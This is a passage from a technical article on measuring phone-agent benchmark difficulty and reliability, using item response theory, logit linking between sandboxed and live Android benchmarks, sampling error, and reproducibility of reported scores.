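as long as each run has at most one kind of fault. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B lost 26.1 points on the tasks with interruptions. If interruptions affected 30% of live runs, and did the same harm there, they would lower its score by about 8 points. Developers with large pools of phones could estimate wₖ from their logs, counting successful runs as well as failures. A list of the causes of failed runs isn't enough, because it leaves out every pop-up that an agent closed without trouble.

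Added faults can also be milder or harsher than real ones. A delay of 1.5 seconds may go unnoticed if the agent takes longer than that to choose its next action. A real page might take ten seconds to load, or load everything except the button the agent needs.

Faults can make each other worse too. Let s₀ be the success rate without faults, s_A and s_B the rates with one fault each, and s_AB the rate with both. Their interaction is

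s_AB − s_A − s_B + s₀

Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks normally, 75% with slow pages and 72% with pop-ups. If the two effects added up, it would complete 67% with both. If it completes only 55%, the interaction is −12 percentage points. This could happen when a pop-up loads late and appears just as the agent taps something else, so the tap lands on the pop-up. AndroidReality can't measure such interactions because it adds only one kind of perturbation to each task.

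Errors that make a simulated app too easy are also more likely to go unnoticed than errors that make it too hard. ScaleWoB's checks find copies that are too hard, because a broken button makes an agent fail and a person then looks into it. But if the real app asks for a phone number halfway through a booking and the copy's makers didn't know to include that step, the agent completes the simulated booking and nobody investigates.

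### A crossed design

The best way to separate these causes would be to vary the task, the app version and the device independently, using the same agents throughout. Researchers could choose 30 errands and write a short and a long form of each. For example, the short form might be to find a café, and the long form to find one and send its address to a friend. They would run both forms in a simulated copy of the app, an older version of the live app and the current version, each on an emulator and on a physical phone. With these 12 combinations, each agent would need 360 runs to attempt every errand once in each combination, or 1,080 runs for three attempts.

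The table gives invented results for one agent, averaged over the short and long forms.

| App | Emulator (%) | Physical phone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated copy | 80 | 80 |
| Live app, older version | 62 | 71 |
| Live app, current version | 60 | 69 |

In this example, the app update lowers the score by two points on either device. Changing the device doesn't affect the score on the copy but makes a nine-point difference on the live apps, perhaps because they run extra checks when they detect an emulator. A typical comparison of a sandbox on an emulator with a live app on a phone would show only the 11-point drop from 80% to 69%. Separate results for the short and long forms would show whether live apps lower scores more on longer tasks, as they should if faults accumulate from step to step.

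The runs would need matched accounts and a random order, so that temporary problems with an app didn't affect only one agent. The same judge should grade every run from its screenshots, including runs in the copy. State checks could then grade the copy's runs again to measure the judge's errors with little extra work.

Some combinations would be impossible because some live apps block emulators and some companies force users to update. Researchers could keep those apps in the study on physical phones and report the missing combinations separately.

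## Putting benchmarks on one difficulty scale

Until someone runs a crossed experiment like this, most comparisons of sandboxed and live benchmarks have to rely on published success rates. Averaging these rates across models doesn't reliably measure a benchmark's difficulty, because the average depends on which models were tested. In *HyMobileAgent*, the four general models average 41% on HyMobileWorld, while three specialists from other developers (UI-Venus 1.5, MAI-UI 8B and AutoGLM 9B) average 14%. A team that tested only the specialists would therefore rate the same 150 tasks as far harder than a team that tested only the general models.

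### From percentages to logits

Percentage points are also an uneven unit. An agent that falls from 50% to 40% fails a fifth more tasks than before, while one that falls from 90% to 80% fails twice as many. Logits allow for this. They start from the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and take the natural logarithm:

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

| Success rate | Odds | Logit |
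|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 40% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

A fall from 50% to 40% is 0.41 logits, and a fall from 90% to 80% is 0.81. Each logit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

In the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, two models each score about ten points higher on the live MobileWorld-Real than on the sandboxed MobileWorld, but one gain is about twice as large as the other in logits. Qwen-UI-Agent 27B rises from 82.1% to 92.2%, which is 0.95 logits, and Qwen 3.7 Plus rises from 62.3% to 72.7%, which is 0.48.

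Logits become unreliable near the ends of the scale. On AndroidWorld, one more completed task adds 0.03 logits for an agent that has completed 58 of the 116 tasks, but 0.41 for an agent that has completed 113. A score of 100% has no finite logit. Statisticians often avoid this problem by adding half a success and half a failure, which turns 116 out of 116 into 5.45 logits. A perfect score on ten times as many tasks would give 7.75, so the result depends heavily on the number of tasks. Perfect scores on AndroidWorld are therefore of little use for comparing it with other benchmarks.

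### Ability and difficulty as separate numbers

Item response theory (IRT) gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here P is the probability that the agent completes the task. If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. If the agent is one unit above the task, P is 73%, and if it is two units below, P is 12%. In logits the formula is just a subtraction:

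logit(P) = ability − difficulty

Suppose one agent's chance of booking a table is one logit lower than its chance of setting an alarm. Under the Rasch model, the difference must be one logit for every other agent, because ability cancels out when you subtract one task's logit from the other's. Researchers can test the model by checking whether the difference really is the same across agents.

Software fits the model by finding the agent abilities and task difficulties that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Because the fit accounts for which agents attempted each task, a task that only strong agents tried gets a higher difficulty than one with the same failure rate that only weak agents tried. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that, besides what the task demands, fitted difficulty can reflect the task's feasibility, how strictly the checker grades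 it, how familiar it is to the agents, and noise.

A second version of IRT adds a discrimination parameter to each task:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes discrimination as how sharply a question separates test-takers of different abilities. With a discrimination of 2, an agent whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and an agent one unit below succeeds 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, those rates are 62% and 38%. A phone task might have low discrimination if its outcome depends mostly on whether an advertisement appears at a bad moment.

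When tasks differ in discrimination, which one is harder can depend on the agent. In this example, both tasks have the same difficulty parameter, but the stronger agent does worse on the low-discrimination task than on the other, while the weaker agent does better on it.

### Linking benchmarks through shared agents

If one agent scores 70% on a sandboxed benchmark and a different agent scores 40% on a live one, the live tasks may be harder or the second agent may be weaker. Running the same agent on both benchmarks lets us compare their difficulty. Suppose it scores 73% in the sandbox and 50% on live apps. Under the Rasch model, treating each benchmark as a single item, the live benchmark is harder by one logit. Another agent that scored 88% in the sandbox but hasn't been tested on live apps should then score about 73% on them.

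Several shared agents allow a check, because each should give the same shift. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tests this by fitting a line:

new score = α + β × old score

Both scores are first converted to logits or another chosen scale. If the slope β is 1, the new benchmark is harder or easier by the same amount for every model. Otherwise, the difference in difficulty depends on the model's ability. For six models tested on both MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 0.98 in logits but 1.31 in raw percentages. The increase in difficulty therefore looked nearly uniform across models in logits, but not in raw percentages.

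The link fixes only the distance between benchmarks. If you add 5 to every ability and every difficulty, the predictions stay the same, so the zero point is arbitrary. Once the model includes discrimination, the unit is arbitrary too, because you can double all the abilities and difficulties and halve the discriminations without changing them. Each team therefore picks its own scale. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a computer science benchmark, puts Kimi K2.7 at 0 and uses ten points per logit. HyMobileWorld's difficulty can likewise be stated only relative to AndroidWorld or some other reference.

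### The Rosetta Stone method

Developers often publish only a benchmark's average score, without the result of each task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore adapt the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

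The slope reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If every task in one benchmark has a difficulty of 0, while another has half its tasks at −2 and half at +2, an agent with an ability of 0 scores 50% on both. If its ability rises to 1, it scores 73% on the uniform benchmark but only 61% on the mixed one, a gain of 0.45 logits instead of 1. If live apps then made every task in the mixed benchmark one logit harder, the score of the agent with an ability of 1 would fall from 61% to 50%, a drop of 0.45 logits. Gaps between benchmark averages can therefore understate how much the difficulty of individual tasks changes.

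Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, to ensure enough overlap, then fitted their formula to the remaining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The software starts with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1, then adjusts them to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. To fix the scale, the team sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65.

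The formula predicts many scores well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks that have more than 40 scores. Its errors follow a pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and several Claude models doing worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that developers optimise their models for different things, which a single capability number can't represent.

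The paper lists other limits too. Its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because most models still score near the bottom, where the curve is flat. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give its results double weight, even though it adds no new data. Errors in the benchmarks and differences in how testers ran the models also affect the estimates.

Ho and colleagues left out systems that developers had heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, such as the many agents built for SWE-bench Verified. This makes sense for tracking general AI progress, but many specialist phone agents are optimised in nearly the same way. Excluding them would improve the fit by discarding the results that contradict it.

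### From AndroidWorld to HyMobileWorld

The logits in the next table are calculated from the percentages in *HyMobileAgent*, which doesn't report logits. The gap is the AndroidWorld logit minus the HyMobileWorld logit, so a larger gap means a bigger drop on live apps. The average gap for the four general models is 1.23. Subtracting this average from a model's AndroidWorld logit gives its predicted HyMobileWorld logit.

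| Model | AndroidWorld (logits) | HyMobileWorld (logits) | Gap | Predicted HyMobileWorld (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 1.40 | 0.08 | 1.32 | 54 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 0.88 | −0.38 | 1.26 | 41 | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.24 | −0.98 | 1.22 | 27 | 27.3 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.92 | −0.21 | 1.13 | 42 | 44.7 |
| HyMobileAgent | 1.56 | −0.32 | 1.88 | 58 | 42.0 |
| MAI-UI 8B | 0.88 | −1.96 | 2.85 | 41 | 12.3 |
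| UI-Venus 1.5 (30B) | 1.24 | −2.23 | 3.47 | 50 | 9.7 |

A single difficulty number works well for the four general models. Predicting each model's score from the average gap of the other three gives an error of at most 3.3 percentage points. This doesn't show that logits are better than percentages, because the four models also lose similar numbers of percentage points (27 to 30). Most of their scores are near the middle of the scale, where equal gaps in logits are also roughly equal gaps in percentage points.

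The same number gives badly wrong predictions for the specialists, such as 50% for UI-Venus 1.5, which scored 9.7%. Adding a slope for each benchmark wouldn't help. GPT-5.4-Pro and MAI-UI 8B both scored 70.7% on AndroidWorld, but they scored 40.7% and 12.3% on HyMobileWorld. Any curve that converts AndroidWorld scores into HyMobileWorld scores would give both models the same prediction. Among the four general models, AndroidWorld logits account for 98% of the variation in HyMobileWorld logits, although a close fit to four points is weak evidence. Among all seven models, they account for 4%.

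The gap between AndroidWorld and HyMobileWorld scores varies across models, which makes missing scores hard to estimate. AutoGLM 9B scored 20.7% on HyMobileWorld, but *HyMobileAgent* lists no AndroidWorld score for it. Adding the general models' average gap gives an estimate of about 47%, while adding the average gap of MAI-UI and UI-Venus gives about 86%.

### Differential functioning

Differential functioning means that a test is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. A difference in average scores isn't enough to show it, because one group may be more able. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which examines a safety benchmark, follows the usual procedure. In its data, models that users can reach only through the developer's service pass 78% of the time on average, and models with downloadable weights pass 51%. To account for this gap, the analysis matches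 the models on fitted ability, then checks whether they still differ on particular items.

GPT-5.4-Pro and MAI-UI 8B are a matched pair of this kind because they have the same AndroidWorld score. But if AndroidWorld overstates MAI-UI's ability, the two models aren't equally able, and HyMobileWorld may be measuring them correctly. Two benchmarks aren't enough to tell which one is functioning differently, but more benchmarks can help. The next table shows how far, in logits, three models are from Gemini 3.1 Pro, based on the success rates given earlier.

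| Benchmark | Seed 2.0 Pro | MAI-UI-8B | UI-Venus-1.5-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (sandboxed) | −0.48 | −0.52 | −0.16 |
| MobileWorld (sandboxed) | +0.21 | −1.30 | −1.91 |
| HyMobileWorld (live) | −0.29 | −2.04 | −2.31 |
| RealMobile (live) | −0.35 | −2.44 | −3.06 |
| MobileWorld-Real (live) | – | – | −2.54 |

If each model had one ability and all the benchmarks had the same slope, the numbers in each column would be equal. Seed 2.0 Pro stays fairly close to Gemini on every benchmark. UI-Venus is almost level with Gemini on AndroidWorld but about two to three logits behind on the others, including the other sandbox, so AndroidWorld is the exception. The pattern for MAI-UI is less clear. Its deficit grows from AndroidWorld to MobileWorld and again on the two live benchmarks, so something about the live tests probably widens the gap.

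Narrow training, discussed earlier, is the most obvious cause. Tencent trained its agent on real and simulated apps as well as AndroidWorld. That agent's gap is 0.65 logits larger than the general models' average, while MAI-UI's is 1.6 logits larger and UI-Venus's is 2.2 larger. Its smaller gap fits this explanation, although Tencent also wrote the benchmark.

Language could contribute, because HyMobileWorld uses Chinese apps. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tests translated questions for differential functioning. On MGSM, a set of maths problems, an average of 48% of the questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, with a mean shift of 1.14 logits. On MMLU, 32% did, with a mean shift of 1.50 logits. These shifts are large, but the means ignore direction, so questions that became harder and questions that became easier could partly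 cancel out in a total score. The shifts also come from text questions, which involve no tapping or unfamiliar icons.

Differences in set-up may also explain the difference in scores. The specialists' developers appear to have reported the AndroidWorld scores themselves, while Tencent ran every model on HyMobileWorld. A specialist may depend on a particular prompt or screenshot size that its developers know better than Tencent does.

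Grouping the models into "general" and "specialist" could mislead. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* fixed its groups before the analysis, but the two groups here stand out partly because their results differ. Model size, language or the age of the training data might divide the models equally well.

### When the shift changes sign

The next table shows the same calculation for the scores in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*. A positive number means the model did better on the second benchmark.

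| Model | MobileWorld to MobileWorld-Real (logits) | MobileWorld-Real to AndroidDaily (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.51 | +0.88 |
| Qwen-UI-Agent 35B | +1.32 | +0.80 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | +1.06 | +0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.98 | +0.88 |
| Qwen-UI-Agent 27B | +0.95 | +1.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.91 | +0.76 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B | +0.87 | +1.19 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | +0.48 | +0.39 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.29 | +0.22 |
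| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct | −0.49 | +1.18 |

Under the Rasch model, MobileWorld-Real can't be easier than MobileWorld for nine models and harder for one. If each benchmark has its own slope, which benchmark is easier can change as ability rises, but only once, because two such curves cross at most once. These results would require two changes, because UI-Venus (17.1% on MobileWorld) did better on live apps, GUI-Owl (43.9%) did worse, and all eight models above 55% did better.

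GUI-Owl's drop might be partly due to chance, since the MobileWorld set has only 117 tasks. Chance is a less convincing explanation for why GUI-Owl beat the other specialist, UI-Venus, by 27 points on MobileWorld when the two were less than a point apart on MobileWorld-Real. Correcting the live scores for the model judge's errors, as in the section on grading, makes the disagreement larger, moving GUI-Owl's shift from −0.49 to −0.84 and Gemini's from +1.51 to +1.64.

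A single scale is still somewhat useful here. Across the ten models, a straight line from MobileWorld logits accounts for 77% of the variation in MobileWorld-Real logits, so a high score on MobileWorld is a fair sign of a high score on this live benchmark. But the scale can't provide one figure for how much easier or harder the live test is, because the average shift of +0.79 has the wrong sign for GUI-Owl and is only about half of Gemini's shift.

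The table's last column compares two live benchmarks. All ten shifts are positive, but they range from 0.22 to 1.19, so the shift isn't constant even between live benchmarks. Adding GELab-Zero-4B, a small specialist model with no MobileWorld score in the report, widens the range. It completed 31.3% of MobileWorld-Real and 73.4% of AndroidDaily, a shift of 1.80. StepFun made both GELab-Zero and AndroidDaily, so familiarity may have helped the model.

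Some methods allow for such exceptions. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) gives each benchmark a curve on a shared ability scale. If every curve always rises with ability, the models rank the same on every benchmark, so the method offers an optional correction for models that depart from that ranking. The correction can describe GUI-Owl's result after the fact, but it doesn't explain why the result occurred.

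### Results for individual tasks

To find out why an agent's results don't fit the scale, evaluators need a response matrix, a table with a row for each agent, a column for each task, and a 1 for success or 0 for failure in each cell. Two agents with the same average can succeed on very different tasks. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares two language models whose totals differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One is better at ordering adjectives, and the other at a type of logic puzzle.

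The LSIRM in the title extends IRT by placing test-takers and questions on a kind of map. After allowing for ability and difficulty, it predicts a higher chance of success when a test-taker and a question are close together. An agent trained on Chinese shopping apps might be close to the shopping tasks and far from the calendar ones. The paper uses results from 1,348 language models, far more than there are phone agents with published scores.

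Stanford's AIMS Lab publishes a response matrix for AndroidWorld that covers all 116 tasks but only three agents. The agents completed 94.8%, 91.4% and 76.7% of the tasks, failing 6, 10 and 27 respectively. All three failed the task of transcribing a video, so at least 75 tasks had no failures. The Rasch model can't give those tasks a difficulty without extra assumptions, because any sufficiently low value fits. The remaining tasks can only have solve rates of zero, one third or two thirds.

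More agents would help, though probably not enough to rank individual tasks. *FrontierCS 2* fits its scale to thirteen agents and still treats each task's difficulty as too uncertain to put the tasks in order. Many major agent benchmarks also have no public results for individual tasks, according to *Agent psychometrics* (2026). Messier, the collection of agent results by Krsteski and colleagues, comes closest to offering such results for a live and a sandboxed benchmark together. It has task results for 82 agents on OSWorld, a resettable desktop benchmark, and for 10 agents on the live websites of Online-Mind2Web. At most ten agents could therefore be used to link the two benchmarks. The grading also differs, since programs check OSWorld and people check Online-Mind2Web.

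Repeated attempts can partly make up for a shortage of agents, because a success rate carries more information than a single pass or failure. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a method that uses success rates estimated difficulty reliably with as few as two test-takers, and needed 30 to 60 times fewer test-takers than a method that uses single results. But the simulated rates had a random error of only one percentage point. If an agent completes a task half the time, measuring its success rate that precisely takes about 2,500 attempts, which is practical for a short text question but not for a phone task that lasts several minutes. With ten attempts, the typical error is about 16 points.

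### Difficulty as a distribution

A single difficulty number also doesn't show how difficulty varies across a benchmark's tasks. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing a benchmark by the distribution of its task difficulties. The paper studies 25 benchmarks, with tasks including maths, coding, science and agent tasks, but no phone benchmarks.

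For most of these, the team ran 12 language models of very different sizes on each question, with 4 to 32 attempts. For the four agent benchmarks, they used existing results from 15 to 66 models. They then fitted a Rasch model to each benchmark and rescaled the difficulties so that the easiest task is 0 and the hardest is 1.

One of their two measures compares the tasks with an even spread. If z₍ᵢ₎ is the difficulty of the i-th easiest of n tasks, the mismatch is

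(1/n) Σ |z₍ᵢ₎ − (i − ½)/n|

Suppose four phone tasks have difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. Evenly spread tasks would be at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so the mismatch is (0.125 + 0.275 + 0.425 + 0.125)/4, or about 0.24. The other measure is the largest gap between neighbouring tasks, which is 0.8 here. An agent could improve a good deal on tasks with difficulties between 0.2 and 1 without scoring higher on this benchmark.

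Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, had a gap of 0.165, so large gaps weren't confined to short tests. Sun and colleagues also show that the imbalance can affect rankings. They removed questions from eight maths benchmarks to even out their difficulty, then compared each benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, and for Minerva-Math it rose from 0.60 to 0.79.

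Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread of difficulty as a neutral default when testers don't know which difficulties matter. Phone testers can set a better target by sampling real requests. If most people want simple things done, a benchmark with many easy tasks represents them well, even though its scores will make it hard to tell the best agents apart.

For most of the 25 benchmarks, the plain Rasch model did better than the version with discrimination on a statistical test that penalises extra parameters. This is consistent with the poor results for phone agents, since questions within one benchmark resemble each other much more than AndroidWorld tasks resemble HyMobileWorld tasks.

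The published distributions can't show whether one benchmark is harder than another, because each has its own scale from 0 to 1. A comparison of live and sandboxed tasks would have to fit both sets together, using agents tested on both, without rescaling each set separately. If live apps made every task slightly harder, the whole distribution would shift. If they caused trouble only in apps with logins and advertisements, most tasks would stay where they were and a few would become much harder. Both could lower the average score by the same amount, but developers would respond to them differently.

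### Data for a sound link

The crossed design described earlier would supply the best data. Because it uses the same errands in a live app and in a resettable copy, the link wouldn't depend entirely on agents having one fixed ability. For agent i on errand j, researchers could then fit

logit(P) = θᵢ − bⱼ − L(δ + γGᵢ)

where θᵢ is the agent's ability and bⱼ is the errand's difficulty in the copy. L is 1 on the live app and 0 in the copy, and Gᵢ is 1 for a specialist and 0 for a general model. The difficulty that live apps add for general models is δ, and γ is the extra amount for specialists. The scores on AndroidWorld and HyMobileWorld give rough values of 1.23 for δ and 1.9 for γ (leaving out Tencent's own agent), but those figures mix the environment with different tasks, apps and graders. Matched errands would remove most of that mixture.

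Each agent would need the same software, settings and grader on live apps and in the sandbox. Researchers should record every attempt separately, with its date and any environment error.

Costa calculates that with six or seven shared systems, a link can reliably detect a slope only if it differs from 1 by about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 systems, if they were as noisy and as widely spread as those in his data. The links between live and sandboxed phone benchmarks discussed here use 7 to 11 models. Costa also recommends choosing systems from across the range of scores and from different model families. For phone agents, that would mean including specialists from several developers, so that γ doesn't just reflect one company's training.

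Testing 30 agents on 100 errands, with three attempts at each, would require 9,000 live runs and another 9,000 in the copies. If every live run took 40 minutes, AndroidDaily's time limit, 100 phones could finish the live runs in 60 hours, while the three phones used for MobileBench-OL would need 83 days. Datasets of this size already exist in other fields. In *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), a security benchmark, 11 agents made four attempts at each of 250 tasks, or 11,000 runs, and the team released the 4,400 runs on its public tasks.

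## Sampling error and repeatability

A second run of a benchmark would give a slightly different success rate. The agent might choose another action on the same screen, because language models usually pick their output partly at random. A live app might load slowly that day or have a new layout. Separately, the agent might have completed more tasks if the testers had written different ones of the same kind.

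### The choice of tasks

In *HyMobileAgent*, Tencent's own agent scores 42.0% on HyMobileWorld's 150 tasks and Seed 2.0 Pro scores 44.7%. If the tasks are a random sample of everyday requests, the standard error of a success rate p on n tasks is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error for a score of 42.0% on 150 tasks is 4.0 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 8 points, so it runs from 34% to 50%. Seed's interval runs from 37% to 53%. The difference between the two agents is 2.7 points, plus or minus 11, so the totals don't show which is better.

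Two other scores on the benchmark, 12.3% and 9.7%, don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 150, so Tencent may have averaged several runs for some models. Averaging would narrow the intervals, but not nearly enough to separate these two agents.

These intervals estimate how an agent would perform on tasks like the 150. Someone who cares only about those exact tasks can ignore the error from choosing them, but most people quote a benchmark to predict how an agent will handle other requests. The formula also assumes that tasks are independent. An agent that can't work one app's date picker may fail every task that uses it, so the interval should be wider than the formula gives.

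### Paired results

Both agents attempted the same 150 tasks, so results for each task would allow a more precise comparison. Only the tasks that exactly one agent completes affect the difference, as in the paired experiments described earlier. If one agent alone completes b tasks and the other alone completes c, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(b + c)/n, where n is the number of tasks. Seed leads by four tasks. If that lead comes from 20 such tasks, split 12 to 8, the 95% margin is about 6 points instead of 11. If it comes from 60, the margin is about 10.

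*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare agents' settings. The test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each disagreement were equally likely to favour either side. Seed's best possible split is 4 to 0, and a split that uneven would happen by chance 12.5% of the time (2 × ½⁴). This is above the usual 5% threshold, so no pattern of single-run results could establish Seed's lead. Reaching the threshold would take at least six wins and no losses.

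Favreau and colleagues removed one component of their system at a time and ran each version twice on the same 90 AndroidWorld tasks. The full system scored 79.4%, and the version without its loop detector scored 80.0%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 0.6-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points. Pairing the results by task halves that margin, giving an interval from −5.0 to +6.1 points. This is still too wide to detect a three-point effect, so the result doesn't show that the loop detector is useless.

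### Repeated runs

An agent's total score can stay the same between runs even when its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass.

Repeating the runs reduces the error from the agent's randomness but not from the choice of tasks. If pᵢ is the agent's chance of completing task i, the variance of its average score over n tasks and k runs is

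Var(pᵢ)/n + mean(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/(nk)

The number of runs appears only in the second term. Over two runs, an early version of Favreau and colleagues' system completed 88 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks twice, 17 once and 11 not at all. These counts imply the following 95% margins for its average score of 83.2%.

| Test | Margin (points) |
|---|---|
| 116 tasks, one run | ±6.8 |
| 116 tasks, two runs | ±5.9 |
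| 116 tasks, unlimited runs | ±4.7 |
| 232 tasks, one run | ±4.8 |

Doubling the number of tasks would therefore help about as much as repeating the original ones indefinitely. Repeats are still worthwhile when tasks take a lot of work to write, or when the goal is to test whether a change improved an agent on a fixed set of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that, on a coding benchmark with 500 tasks, detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run scores on that benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 attempts.

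Repeated runs also show how dependable an agent is. Researchers write *pass^k* for the share of tasks completed in all k runs and *pass@k* for the share completed in at least one. An agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks has a pass^3 of 80%, while one with an 80% chance on every task has the same average score but a pass^3 of 51% (0.8³). *Coati* reports that its system averaged 86.5% on AndroidWorld and completed 81.9% of the tasks in all three trials. Most of the system's failures therefore came from a few tasks.

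The final system from Favreau and colleagues averaged 98.0% and had a pass@3 of 100%. Their comparison table puts the 100% beside other systems' single-trial scores, which makes their system look better than it should. The fair comparison uses the 98.0% average, and pass^3 better measures whether the agent will work every time.

### Alternating agents in time

More runs on the same afternoon won't average out a problem that lasts all afternoon. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of the tasks on a live benchmark, and then an app update makes a tenth of the tasks impossible. If one agent finishes testing before the update and the other starts after it, they score 70% and 63%. If they alternate throughout and the update comes halfway, the loss is split evenly and both score 66.5%.

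Conditions can also change in a sandbox. *Coati* alternated its two configurations within every round of its speed tests so that busy model servers would slow both equally. Favreau and colleagues ran most of the reduced versions of their system after the full one, then repeated 90 tasks to check whether timing mattered. The difference was −5.6 points (interval −12.2 to +1.1). They conclude that timing had no effect, but the result is also compatible with a loss of 12 points. They could have avoided this uncertainty by alternating the versions from the start.

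### Sandboxed scores that don't repeat

*AndroidFlux* re-ran many published systems on AndroidWorld. All of them ran in a Docker container, a packaged copy of the whole test environment with its own emulator, and some also ran on an ordinary emulator. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Reported (%) | Emulator (%) | Container (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinalRun | 97.4 | – | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.9 | – | 54.3 |
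| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7 | 61.2 | 51.7 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Thinking | 71.6 | 72.4 | 54.3 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4 | 60.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 54.3 | 48.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.6 | 48.3 | 54.3 |

Of the 18 systems that ran both ways, 12 scored lower in the container, and the average difference was 4.7 points.

Repeated runs help separate chance from the effects of the set-up. *AndroidFlux* ran six models four times each in the same container, with the same app versions and task variants. The gap between a model's best and worst run ranged from 0 to 5.2 points. Small differences remained because screenshots sometimes caught the screen mid-change, earlier tasks left traces on the device, and the model servers' arithmetic varied slightly with their workload. GUI-Owl-7B's emulator and container scores differ by less than its four container runs do, so chance can explain the difference. MAI-UI-8B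 completed 60 tasks in every container run but 71 on the emulator, which suggests that the set-up affected its score. The 25-point drop for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B suggests the same.

FinalRun's 26-point shortfall is also far too large to be chance. *AndroidFlux* ran FinalRun with Gemini Flash 3.0, which may not be the model behind the reported 97.4%. *Coati* ran it with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, measured only 59.9%, and gives two reasons for the gap. First, it held every agent to AndroidWorld's official step limits, about ten steps for a simple task, while the released versions of rival agents plan up to about 120. Second, it gave credit only for work done through the screen, but some rivals' reported successes used the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool for controlling a phone from a computer, to write directly to apps' private databases.

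The step limit probably matters more. *Coati* reports that most of its rivals' failed runs hit the limit. In the early system from Favreau and colleagues, 35 of the 193 successful runs took more actions than the official limit allows. Counting those runs as failures would lower its score from 83.2% to 68.1%, though an agent that knew the limit might take shorter routes.

The evidence on access is weaker. Artemis, another agent in *Coati*'s comparison, scored 77.6% through the screen alone and 76.5% in one trial with ADB. But *Coati* gave no credit for tasks completed through ADB, so it isn't clear how fully that trial tested the advantage of ADB access. *Coati*'s developers also have an interest in rules that suit their own agent. For comparisons with live benchmarks, though, screen-only access is the better rule, because no agent can write to a shopping company's database.

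AndroidWorld fills in task details at random, and the choice of seed can change an agent's score. The early system from Favreau and colleagues completed 91 tasks with seed 30 and 102 with seed 31. Fourteen tasks succeeded only with seed 31 and three only with seed 30. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 1% of the time. Seed 30, which other teams often use, may have produced harder variants for this system, but the single-agent baseline completed 51 tasks with either seed.

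### Criteria for a sound benchmark

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro and colleagues, May 2026) sets out five criteria for test environments and rates existing benchmarks against them.

| Criterion | What it requires | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged verification | The checker reads the stored state of the app or device | Full | Full |
| Realistic environments | The apps look and work like real products | Full | Full |
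| Integrity-checked configurations | Software confirms beforehand that each version of a task is possible, consistent and not already done | Partial | Partial |
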